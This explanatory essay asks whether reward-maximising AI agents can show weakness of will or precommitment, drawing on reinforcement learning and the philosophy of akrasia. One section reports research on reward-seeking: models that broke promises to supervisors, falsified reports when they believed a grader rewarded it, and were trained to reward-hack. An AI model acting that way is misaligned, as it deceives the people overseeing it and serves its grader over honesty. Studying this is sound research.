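# Whether weakness of will and precommitment can arise in reward-maximising agents

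## Reward-maximising agents and the puzzle of self-binding

Weakness of will is failure to act on one's own judgement about what is best, as when someone concludes that a good night's sleep matters more than dessert but orders the dessert anyway. Self-binding is any means by which an agent constrains its own later choice. Precommitment, its best-known form, is a step taken now that makes a later option unavailable or attaches a penalty to it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, collect everyday cases, such as people flushing their cigarettes down the toilet or putting savings into retirement accounts with withdrawal penalties. Many gambling machines in Australia, Canada and Norway make the player set a spending limit beforehand and shut down once the player reaches it. Animals also precommit, and both animals and people will give something up to obtain the constraint.

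Weakness of will and precommitment both seem impossible in an agent that always takes the option it values most. Such an agent appears to be unable to act against its own judgement and to have no reason to restrict its own future choices. Economists have long modelled people this way. Many agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take, are also designed to choose this way.

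### States, actions and values

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent at the front desk of a gym. The agent can buy a membership or go home. If it buys one, it moves inside, where it can exercise or go home. If it exercises, it then enjoys the benefits and the episode ends. The desk, the gym floor and the time after exercising are *states*, and the things the agent can do in each state are *actions*. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. The reward is −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home.

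Later rewards usually count for less. The standard treatment multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so a reward of 30 that is one step away counts as 30γ now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total discounted future reward the agent expects from there, and the value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the total it expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

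With γ at 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to an agent already inside the gym, against 0 for going home. Buying the membership is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9, and the agent buys and then exercises. With γ at 0.5 exercising is worth −1, so an agent inside would go home; buying is then a bare loss of 1, and the agent at the desk never buys. No value of γ makes it buy the membership and skip the exercise, because the calculation at the desk already contains the later choice. (Skalse and Abate built the example around a different way of discounting, under which an agent can do exactly that.)

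The choice rule throughout is to take the action a in the available set A(s) with the highest value Q(s,a). *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that every optimal policy in a finite problem picks its actions from those with the highest optimal value. But an agent can follow the rule without being optimal. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (2011) defines the "greedy policy" over an *approximate* Q, which the agent computes from adjustable weights and which may be inaccurate. Suppose the agent inside the gym, with γ at 0.9, wrongly puts the benefits of exercise at 10. It then values exercise at −7 and goes home, forgoing 11, but it has still taken the action it ranked highest. For the purposes of weakness of will, a value-maximising agent is one that always takes the available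 action with the highest value by its own current estimate.

### Three things "reward-maximising" can mean

That definition concerns how an agent picks its actions. People also call an agent reward-maximising because reward shaped its policy during training, or because reward is its goal. They often mix these three descriptions in informal talk, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI systems.

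An agent trained on reward does not necessarily maximise by construction. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) covers value-based and policy-based methods in separate chapters. A value-based learner estimates Q and picks the action with the highest estimate, while a policy-based learner adjusts its policy directly so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. The resulting network maps situations to action probabilities, and it need not hold a value for each option or compare them. Some methods also train a value estimate alongside the policy, but they use it to guide training, and the policy still picks the action.

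The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. He was rejecting the inference behind a common view, expressed by Everitt and Hutter in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that reinforcement-learning agents have an incentive to take over their own reward sensor, a failure known as wireheading. In the training methods Turner had in mind, reward only alters the network so that certain kinds of action become more likely in certain kinds of situation. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever produced the behaviour, probably a set of routines for spotting trash and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button exists, its training will have given it no motive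 to press it.

Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argued that selecting for something does not in general produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, for example, yet humans generally do not pursue it. Selection for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward in training. If the reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek the goal or red things just as strongly as agents that seek reward. Turner's test for a "reward optimizer" was whether the agent reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

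He allowed exceptions. Value iteration, which passes the value of every reachable reward back through all the states leading to it, produces a policy that pursues reward wherever it lies, and AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, maximises reward by definition. He also said that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap matters because the robot argument depends on the robot having no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

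*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since provided the most direct evidence on trained models. The researchers, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that serves its developers acts like one that serves the grader when the developers and the grader favour the same behaviour, so the researchers trained copies of a model to believe that the two conflict. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For another copy, they swapped the preferences of the grader and the leadership. Each copy then faced a coding task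 that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They tested checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. On neutral matters of coding style, the grader's influence also grew over four checkpoints, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. This makes it harder to attribute the result to a general sensitivity to authorities.

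This is quite different from a robot with no interest in the button, but it does not fully match Turner's reward optimizer either. In the promise test, the same choice leads to both the reward and the finished task, so the model never has to give up one for the other. The study also does not distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

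Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, the use of unintended tricks to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that neither implies the other. A model may learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeker may behave impeccably while it believes that good behaviour scores well. Still, the two seem connected in practice. The team tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack. On one coding-style choice, a version of gpt-oss-120b had an average swing towards the grader of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the swing rose only from 2 to 15.

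Training on reward can make a model seek reward, but does not always do so, and the degree varies with the model and the training. For self-binding, it matters whether an agent maximises reward by construction or merely had its policy shaped by reward. In the first case, whether the agent can act against its own valuation is a matter of logic. In the second, researchers have to measure whether its actions follow its judgements. Even an agent with reward as its goal might fail to act on that goal, as a person with any other goal might.

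### The puzzle

For the agent that maximises by construction, the case against weakness of will is short:

1. At every moment the agent takes the available action that it values most.
2. To be weak-willed is to take one action while valuing another available action more.
3. So the agent is never weak-willed.

In Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, the philosopher Nora Heinzelmann notes that economic models of choice assume that preference, choice and value coincide. This makes it "axiomatically impossible" for an agent to choose A while valuing B more. She imagines a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she really prefers a good night's sleep. The models imply that either the order is half-hearted or the remark is insincere. Heinzelmann considers this restriction mainly terminological, but she also says the models cannot capture cases where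 the choice and the conflicting valuation occur at the same time. A related principle, which philosophers call the law of desire, holds that people do what they most strongly desire. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* describes it as a widely held truism.

The argument's weak point is its second premise, which treats the agent's judgement and its value estimate as the same thing. Akrasia is freely and intentionally acting against one's better judgement, so it requires a conflict between judgement and action. If one part of an agent judges what is best and another computes the values that drive its action, the two can disagree, and the argument fails. The argument holds for the gym agent because it has only one set of numbers.

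The case against self-binding runs as follows:

1. The agent's later choice will be the option it then values most.
2. The agent now ranks those later options as it will rank them then.
3. So the later choice will be the one it wants now, and there is nothing to bind against.

The highest value in a set of options is never lower than the highest value in a part of that set, so removing options can never make the agent better off. Suppose the front desk sells, for 0.5, a lock that prevents the agent from going home once it is inside. With γ at 0.9, the agent would have exercised anyway, so the lock only lowers the value of joining from 8.9 to 8.4. With γ at 0.5, the lock would force the agent into exercise that it values at −1, so it does better to leave at once. Kurth-Nelson and Redish find the same obstacle in standard models of learning from reward, where an agent that will prefer the smaller,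 sooner reward at the moment of choice already prefers it beforehand and so has no reason to take a route that offers only the larger, later one.

The argument again depends on the second premise, which fails for any agent whose ranking changes merely because a reward has come nearer. It also assumes that removing an option changes nothing else, which is false whenever somebody else would respond to the removal.

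A value-maximising agent compares its options afresh in every state. It follows a plan only while the plan ranks highest, when a commitment would add nothing, and drops it once another option ranks higher. Anything that kept the agent to the plan after that would have to come from outside the comparison or change its inputs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets aside most of the classic problems of self-control on the ground that an AI assistant's actions, unlike a human's, "can credibly commit to carry out a plan", but the choice rule does not supply that ability.

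### Where a constraint can act

The rule "take the action in A(s) with the highest Q(s,a)" has three parts, and a constraint on later choice can change any of them.

It can act on the options, A(s). The gambling machine that shuts down at the limit works this way, as does avoiding a state altogether, since the agent then never faces the options there. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), which studies agents that overweight whatever is immediate but plan with that bias in mind, gives an example in which *adding* a direct route takes the agent past the points where it would have gone astray. A designer can also restrict the options from outside, though the agent is then bound by somebody else. Everitt and Hutter, for example, proposed constraining the agent's actions to remove the incentive to wirehead.

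A constraint can also act on the values, Q. A withdrawal penalty leaves the account holder free to take the money out but lowers the value of doing so. In the same example from *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, a tiny increase in the final reward, with no path added, is enough to keep the later agent on course, and the earlier agent would give up a good deal for it. The distinction between changing options and changing values is partly a matter of description, since a large enough penalty has the same effect on a maximiser as removing the option.

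Changing the selection rule is different in kind, because it leaves the options and their values as they were. Not every such change is self-binding. Skalse and Abate describe the common "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how closely choice follows value. With γ at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the agent inside the gym goes home about one time in ten, although it values exercise at 11 and going home at 0. This happens by chance, not because of any earlier decision by the agent. A resolution would be a selection rule that carries out the earlier plan even where the present values favour something else. When it did so, the agent would no longer be value-maximising in the strict sense.

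In practice it may be hard to tell which part of the rule a constraint affects. Kurth-Nelson and Redish count a promise to oneself as a purely internal form of precommitment. Such a promise may work by adding a penalty for breaking it, in which case it has changed the values and the agent is maximising as before. Or it may determine the action whatever the values are. Someone who sees only that the agent kept its promise cannot tell which of these happened.

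## Two meanings of weakness of will

People use "weakness of will" for two different failures. One is akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement, as when a diner orders dessert though she thinks she shouldn't. The other is giving up a resolution too readily, as when she resolves in the morning to skip dessert but changes her mind when the menu arrives. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone, and an artificial agent would need different mechanisms for each.

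### Akrasia and its lookalikes

Akrasia, understood as free and intentional action against one's better judgement, requires the agent to hold that judgement at the time of acting. The judgement must also be an overall one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a man who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal although he judges the cereal healthier. He may still think the mousse is the better dessert, in which case he is not acting against his better judgement. A "better judgement" is a judgement about which option is better, and it can be wrong.

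A person who could not have resisted an urge does not act freely, so she acts from compulsion rather than weakness of will. Ignorance is not weakness of will either, because an agent that does not know an option is better has no judgement to act against. The gym agent was ignorant in this way, since it underestimated the benefits of exercise.

Changes of mind are harder to exclude, because they can be very brief. Thero's *Two Varieties of Akrasia* (2024) distinguishes "Greek" akrasia, in which desire disturbs the agent's beliefs at the moment of action, from "Augustinian" akrasia, in which the beliefs stay intact and the agent wills the worse action anyway. In the Greek kind, the agent may briefly think that the better action is not best after all, think that she can somehow do both, or lose sight of what she believes. Thero's example of the Augustinian kind is Augustine's account of stealing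 pears as a youth, when he knew the theft was wicked and enjoyed it for that reason. By the definition above, only the Augustinian kind is akrasia, because the Greek kind is a momentary change of mind or lapse of knowledge.

In *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Tenenbaum answers the sceptical view that every apparent case of akrasia is a momentary change of mind. He describes a divorce lawyer who has long judged, for excellent reasons, that he must not gossip about a famous client. At a party he tells a salacious story about her and regrets it at once. If he changed his mind, he gave up a stable judgement without new information, for reasons he could see were bad, and then returned to it immediately. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and the explanation is more complicated.

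The argument is weaker when something predictably shifts the agent's ranking. Tenenbaum himself mentions the psychologist George Ainslie, who argues that people discount future rewards in a way that makes their preferences switch as a reward comes near. A brief change of mind in such an agent needs no special explanation.

### Hare's denial

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that akrasia is impossible. In his view, a judgement such as "I ought to stop drinking" is meant to guide conduct, so it must settle the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, "Let me stop drinking", settles that question, so anyone who accepts the judgement also accepts the command. Accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out when the time comes, if one can. So a man who can stop drinking but doesn't does not really judge that he ought to stop.

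Hare explained apparent counterexamples in two ways. Some people are psychologically unable to do otherwise, as he thought Medea was. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the recognised authorities, would say they ought. Such people exist, but they do not account for every case. J. L. Austin imagined taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there was one for each guest. He does not lose control in this example, and he observed that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

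Anyone who rejects Hare's conclusion must still explain why failing to do what one thinks best seems odd. Hare pointed out that if judgements about what is best had no special connection with action, such a failure would be no odder than failing to pick up the roundest stone nearby. An account of akrasia therefore has to let these judgements guide action without guaranteeing that people act on them.

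### Davidson's triad

Donald Davidson tried to provide such an account in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). He began with three claims that all seem true and seem unable to be true together:

1. If an agent wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes herself free to do either, she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
2. If an agent judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
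3. There are akratic actions.

The first claim, which links wanting to doing, is a version of the law of desire, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can resist their strongest desire. The second links judging to wanting. Together, they seem to imply that nobody intentionally does *b* while judging *a* better. Davidson nevertheless thought it "absolutely certain" that akratic actions exist.

He kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. Deliberation starts from conditional judgements of the form "in light of *r*, *a* is better than *b*", where *r* is a single consideration, such as cost. The agent can enlarge *r* until it contains everything she considers relevant. This all-things-considered judgement is still conditional, because it states what the considerations favour. She takes a further step when she judges unconditionally that "*a* is better than *b*". The Stanford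 Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an agent who has not taken that step to a detective who observes that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard is guilty.

Davidson's akratic agent, like the detective, stops at a conditional judgement. She judges that abstaining is better, all things considered, but not that it is better unconditionally. The claim linking judging to wanting covers only unconditional judgements, so it does not imply that she wants to abstain more than she wants to drink. According to Tenenbaum, Davidson also held that by drinking she accepts the unconditional judgement that drinking is better. She does not contradict herself, because her judgement in favour of abstaining is only conditional. She is still irrational, because she violates Davidson's principle of continence, which requires agents to do what they judge best in light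 of all their reasons.

Most later philosophers think this leaves out the central case. Michael Bratman described a man called Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam seems to have concluded unconditionally that abstaining would be best. Davidson has to deny this, much as Hare would have to say that Sam's judgement is insincere.

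If Sam's case is possible, one of the two links must fail. Alfred Mele rejects the link from judging to wanting. In his view, the strength of a want can be out of proportion to the agent's evaluation of its object, for instance because a reward is close. This makes akrasia easy to explain, but Tenenbaum (1999) objects in *The Judgment of a Weak Will* that if motivation can diverge from evaluation, it is hard to see how the akratic agent acts freely, or how she differs from someone under compulsion.

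### The triad in a value-maximising agent

Both of Davidson's links hold for a value-maximising agent with a single value function. For this agent, judging an action better and wanting it more both amount to assigning it a higher Q-value, and the selection rule picks the action with the highest Q-value. The agent therefore cannot act akratically. Hare's claim that choices infallibly reveal evaluations is true of this agent, though it is very implausible about people.

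Davidson's solution does not help with the gym agent, because it requires weighing all the considerations to be a separate step from reaching a verdict. The agent does both in one step when it computes the discounted sums, which are 11 for exercising and 0 for going home.

An agent with randomness in its selection rule, such as the Boltzmann-rational agent, does not always do what it most wants, but this is not akrasia. An akratic person has a reason for what she does, such as the pleasure of the wine, and acts on it although she thinks it insufficient. When the random agent chooses a lower-ranked action, this is closer to a slip of the hand.

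Akrasia is possible when an agent's judgement is separate from the values that select its action. Suppose the gym agent has two processes for evaluating exercise. The first correctly estimates the benefits at 30, so the agent judges exercise to be worth 11. The second estimates them at 10, and so assigns exercise a value of −7. If the second process selects the action, the agent goes home while judging that it would do better to exercise. It still maximises the values that control it, but those values no longer express its judgement.

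Two sets of numbers are not enough for weakness of will, though. The verdict has to be the agent's own. A stored statement of what its designers consider best would be what Hare calls an "inverted commas" judgement, which reports other people's values. The verdict also has to influence action at least sometimes, or ignoring it would be no more remarkable than judging a stone to be the roundest and not picking it up. And if the controlling values would win however strong the opposing verdict was, the agent seems compelled rather than weak-willed.

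An agent of this sort is not necessarily worse for being akratic. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but helps him instead. Philosophers such as Nomy Arpaly take this as evidence that an akratic agent can act for better reasons than those she based her judgement on. (Tenenbaum doubts that Huck really makes the judgement.) Traditionalists reply that someone who acts against her own conclusion reasons badly, even if things turn out well.

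The same dispute arises over artificial agents in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), which deals with belief. An epistemically akratic agent holds a conclusion while judging that its evidence does not support it. In the paper's example, the process that keeps the agent's conclusions has better information than the process that assesses them. Making the agent defer to its self-assessment would therefore remove the akrasia but make it handle its conclusions worse. Critics can object that such an agent succeeds by luck, since it would ignore its self-assessment just as readily when the assessment was correct. The paper answers that the agent does discriminate between cases. Where the evidence behind a conclusion is sound, the appropriate repair is to give the assessing process access to that evidence.

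### An akratic robot

Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, worked out a formal definition of akrasia for robots. They held that only persons can suffer from the full condition, because only persons have conscious experience, but that a badly engineered robot could have a purely "intellectual" version. Their worry was military robots. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of course slides, reproduce the definition. A forbidden action *f* is akratic for an agent if eight conditions hold:

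1. The agent believes that it ought to do another action, *o*.
2. It desires to do *f*.
3. Doing *f* entails not doing *o*.
4. The agent knows this.
5. When it does *f*, its desire to do *f* overrides its belief that it ought to do *o*.
6. It does *f*.
7. It does *f* as a result of the desire.
8. At some later time it believes that it ought to have done *o* instead.

The researchers wrote these conditions in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is a first-order language that describes when events happen and how they change the world. It adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires and intends, and for what the agent ought to do. The obligation operator takes a condition as well as an action, so it expresses "given this, the agent ought to do that". *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) explains that the unconditional "ought"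 of standard deontic logic leads to contradictions.

The definition treats a robot as a fixed base, like an operating system, on which engineers install modules. The base and each module have their own knowledge base, a set of statements that describes them. A robot is akratic if the conditions follow from all the knowledge bases combined, so it can be akratic even when no single module is faulty. Condition 7 becomes the requirement that the action is provable from the robot's knowledge with the desire included, but not without it.

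The researchers illustrated this with Robert, a small humanoid robot with one module for self-defence and another for handling detainees. Enemy "sparkbots" have injured him before, and the scenario assumes that this left him with a desire to destroy them. He is under orders to detain any sparkbot he meets. He captures one and proves to himself that he ought not to destroy it, but destroys it anyway. In a second version, ethical reasoning connected to his operating system controls him, and he resists the desire.

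Unlike the single-valued gym agent, Robert has a belief about what he ought to do that is separate from the desire that moves him. The example therefore supports the claim that akrasia requires a separate judgement. It is not evidence that training on reward would produce such an agent, because the researchers supplied both the belief and the desire.

The researchers acknowledged that condition 5, which they called "humbling", treats overriding as mechanical and leaves out the surge of emotion that people feel when they give in to temptation. In the formal version, the robot simply intends *f* and does not intend *o*, which records that the desire prevailed without describing how.

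The formal version also omits two parts of the ordinary definition of akrasia. It requires the robot to believe that it ought to do *o* when it reasons, which may be before it acts. A robot that lost the belief just before acting and recovered it afterwards could satisfy every formula, even though it had changed its mind by the time it acted. The formal version also doesn't require that the robot could have done *o*. The strength of Robert's desire can range from 1, "slight", to 5, "irresistible", and at 5 he would be under compulsion. The later belief in condition 8 may be unnecessary. Thero, one of the researchers, left regret out of his own core definition ten years later because regret comes after the failure.

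### Holton's alternative

Richard Holton argued in "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999) that ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean a failure to stick to one's intentions, not akrasia. The intentions that matter are *resolutions*, which a person forms to hold out against inclinations she expects to have later. On Holton's account, someone is weak-willed if she unreasonably revises a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

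Suppose a man expects to feel lazy on Tuesday, so he resolves on Monday to run five miles the next day. If he feels lazy on Tuesday and decides not to run, he is weak-willed. If he breaks his leg that morning and stays in, he is not, because it is reasonable to revise his plan. Someone who keeps changing her mind about where to have dinner is what Holton called capricious, not weak-willed, because she never formed her plan to resist anything.

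Much depends on the word "unreasonably", which Holton did not think a purely descriptive test could replace. Feldman (2013), in *Weakness of Will*, reports that Holton borrowed a criterion from Bratman, by which reconsidering an intention is irrational if it shows a tendency that the agent could not reasonably have. The criterion is vague, and Holton accepted that it should be as vague as the ordinary term.

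Mele disputed the claim about ordinary usage. According to Tenenbaum, Holton had only anecdotal evidence for it, and Mele's more systematic tests did not confirm it. This counts against Holton's account of what the phrase means, but the failure he described may still be real, and Tenenbaum grants that people often fail to act on their intentions.

Tenenbaum himself objects that revising a resolution is not irrational in itself. He imagines a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts, although they would do him no harm. When he is served one, the man reconsiders, decides he should enjoy himself more, and eats it, which seems sensible. Reconsidering would be weak-willed if he had judged that he reasons badly when tempted and ought to stick to his earlier decision. But then he would be acting against his better judgement about whether to reconsider, which is a case of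 akrasia. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, likewise describes the failure that interests Holton as dependent on akrasia, since it is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with akrasia.

Akrasia can occur without a broken resolution. Sam drinks while judging that it would be best to abstain, but he may never have resolved to abstain. A resolution can also be broken without akrasia, as when the runner persuades himself on Tuesday evening that rest would be better for him. His judgement now agrees with his action, so he is not akratic, but he has given in to the laziness that his resolution was meant to defeat. Tenenbaum could reply that the runner still judges that he ought not to reconsider, but the runner may have talked himself out of that judgement too, or never have made it.

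Alison McIntyre, who developed Holton's account in 2006, thought that rationalising in this way is typically worse than breaking the resolution while admitting that one ought to keep it. The person who admits this is at least still clear about her reasons.

Radoilska's claim of dependence is also doubtful for artificial agents. An agent that foresees a change in its ranking has a reason to resolve now not to act on its later preference, even if it would never act against the ranking it has when it acts.

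### What an agent needs in order to have a resolution

A value-maximising agent cannot be weak-willed in Holton's sense either. It may have a plan, but it compares its options again in every state, so it has no resolution to revise.

To have a resolution, an agent must at least store its intentions separately from its current values and consult them when it acts. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) models this storage formally. The agent has a set of beliefs and a set of intended actions, each with a time, such as buying food at time 0 and equipment at time 1. *Coherence* between the two sets requires the agent to believe that some single course of events meets the preconditions of all its intended actions. When the agent receives new information, it revises its beliefs and then its intentions.

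In one of the paper's examples, an agent called Bobby intends to buy both food and equipment but believes it lacks the money for both. Its intentions are still coherent, because it could rob a bank in between. Bobby has thereby committed itself to a robbery that it never intended and is not aware of. For an agent that would never want to rob a bank, the paper's remedy is to remove robbery from its available actions.

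Coherence explains why an agent that breaks its leg should drop a resolution to run, since it can no longer run. It cannot explain why the agent should resist laziness, because a lazy agent can still run. But an agent shouldn't keep every resolution it is able to carry out. Holton gives the example of a foolish resolution to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, which only a stubborn agent would keep at any cost. An agent therefore needs a rule for reconsidering a resolution that discounts the inclinations the resolution was meant to defeat but takes other reasons into account. To apply this rule, the agent must have foreseen those inclinations and recorded them.

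The stored intention must also be able to determine the action when the agent's current values favour something else. Whether it can do so without outside enforcement is disputed. But an agent that always carried out its stored intentions could never be weak-willed in Holton's sense. For that, the agent must be able to reconsider an intention, and there must be a standard by which it sometimes should not reconsider.

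## Whether anyone can resist their strongest desire

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can keep a resolution when they would rather do something else. These philosophers accept the law of desire, according to which someone who acts intentionally does what she most strongly desires among the things she believes she can do. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, illustrates the difficulty with Sally, a dieter who is out with friends when the dessert cart arrives. If her strongest desire is to eat the key lime pie, the law implies that she will eat it and won't try to stop herself, so willpower seems impossible. If her strongest desire is to stay on the diet, she will stay on it without any effort of will, so willpower seems unnecessary.

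This puzzle concerns only synchronic self-control, resisting a desire while it is one's strongest. It does not arise when someone arranges matters in advance. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, describes someone who sees on Wednesday that he must work late on Friday and expects to be tempted by the pub. He emails his friends to say that he won't be there, so that they would make fun of him if he turned up. When he sends the email on Wednesday, he is doing what he most wants to do.

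### The puzzle

The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith set out the puzzle in two papers of 1996 and 1997. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Whenever people do something intentionally, they want to do it more than anything else they believe they can do at the time.
2. People sometimes keep themselves from doing what they most want to do, at the very time they most want it, because they see that they shouldn't do it.
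3. When people control themselves in this way, they do so intentionally.

Kennett and Smith called the law of desire a truism, but their wording of it has counterexamples. Mele imagines Joe, who most wants to dribble one basketball with his left hand while tossing another into the air with his right. He drops the second ball but keeps dribbling the first. Joe dribbles intentionally, although he most wanted to do both at once. In Mele's revised version, people who act intentionally do, *or try to do*, what they are most strongly motivated to do. This version allows someone to do several things at once and to want some of them less than others.

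The repair does not solve the puzzle. In *An Argument for the Law of Desire*, Barnes (2019) describes the essential claim as that agents always act on their strongest *proximal* motivation, meaning motivation to act right now. Barnes also notes that such a law would threaten human freedom, because it would greatly limit what agents could have done given their motivational state.

### What "strongest" means

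Suppose the strongest desire is defined as whichever one wins. Then Sally must have wanted to stay on her diet more if she refuses the pie, and wanted the pie more if she eats it. No behaviour could count against the law that people always act on their strongest desire, and the law could not explain any behaviour. Irving Thalberg raised doubts of this kind in 1985, when he asked what it could mean to rank a person's desires by strength.

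Mele answers that motivational strength is a causal power. A desire is strong to the degree that it tends to produce an attempt to satisfy it, and it has this tendency before anyone acts. Sripada compares this with fragility, since a vase can be very fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, a powerful desire may never lead to action because a more powerful one outweighs it. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (Burdman, 2025) repeats Mele's example of a man who is struck by lightning and left permanently unable to attempt anything. There is still a fact about which of his desires was strongest at the time.

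On this reading the law could be false, because a bias somewhere between desire and action might sometimes make an agent act on a weaker desire instead of a stronger one. Mele defends a version of the law but accepts that such a bias is possible.

Finding out whether anyone ever resists their strongest desire is much harder, because people cannot directly observe the causal power of their desires. How intense a desire feels is a poor guide to that power. Mele gives the example of a psychiatrist who has an intense urge to sleep with a patient and a much less vivid, but stronger, inclination not to. He also cites a study in which Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues asked people to rate their everyday desires. When people made no effort to resist desires they had rated "irresistible", they acted on only 71% of them. When they did try to resist, they succeeded 74% of the time. These ratings therefore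 cannot be measuring causal power, which is the kind of strength the law of desire is about.

Burdman thinks that the ordinary notion of a strong desire covers several properties, and that none of them has a better claim than the others to be what strength is. A desire can be strong in how it feels, in how highly the person values its object, or in how much it motivates. It can also be persistent, like a professional athlete's desire to win, which lasts through years of pain and strict schedules. Or it can recur often, like the desire of Renata, Burdman's example of a teenager who thinks about buying an electric guitar several times a day. A desire can have one of these properties without another. For example, someone who believes he can do nothing to stop a war may think constantly about wanting it to end, without being motivated to do anything in particular.

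If Burdman is right, people often resist a desire that is their strongest in *some* respect, which is consistent with the law. Mele agrees, for example, that someone can control the desire she feels most intensely. The puzzle arises only when the desire being resisted is the one with the most motivational strength.

The distinction matters for artificial agents too. Burdman discusses Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that to desire something is to treat it as a reward in the sense used in reinforcement learning, and to desire it strongly is to treat it as a large reward. But in a reward-maximising agent, the counterpart to motivational strength is *value*, which includes later rewards, because the agent chooses by value rather than by the size of the next reward. The gym agent from the opening example, with its discount factor at 0.9, receives −16 for exercising and 0 for going home,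 yet it exercises because the value of exercising, including the later benefits, is 11.

### A reward function for every policy

The empty reading of "strongest" has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning. Take any policy π that picks one action in each state, however foolish, and define a reward function by

R(s,a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

In a problem that never ends, an agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, so its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no reward is larger than 1. An agent that departs from π even once loses a reward of 1 and can't recover it later. So π is the optimal policy for this reward function.

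The rewards need a small change if the problem can end. Suppose the gym agent's policy is to go home from the front desk, but to exercise and enjoy the benefits if it is ever inside. With rewards of 1 for obeying the policy and 0 for departing from it, going home gives 1 and ends the episode, whereas buying a membership gives 0 and then 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 after discounting. The agent would therefore do better to break the policy and keep the episode going. Rewards of 0 for obeying and −1 for departing remove this incentive. A policy that chooses at random is also optimal if every reward is 0.

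One can always say that an agent maximises some reward, just as one can always say that a person did what she most wanted. Given its actual rewards, the gym agent would not buy a membership and then go home under any discount factor. But that behaviour is optimal for an agent that gets 0 for buying and going home and −1 for anything else. Calling an agent a reward-maximiser is therefore informative only if we identify the reward independently of its behaviour, for instance by reading it from the program that trained the agent.

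Some economists hold that a person's choices reveal what she prefers, which would mean that everyone who exercises self-control is doing what she ranks highest. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, replies that if *all* behaviour follows the agent's ranking, then following the ranking cannot be what distinguishes self-control from other behaviour.

By contrast, an agent can compute the value of each option and then select the highest. The gym agent, for example, holds the values 11 and 0 before it acts. An engineer could read them and predict that the agent will exercise, then lower its estimate of the benefits from 30 to 10 and predict that it will go home. The law of desire is true of this agent in the causal sense, because its designer built it to select the option with the highest value. The law would be false if the selection step were faulty, and it is false of the Boltzmann-rational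 agent, which chooses partly at random.

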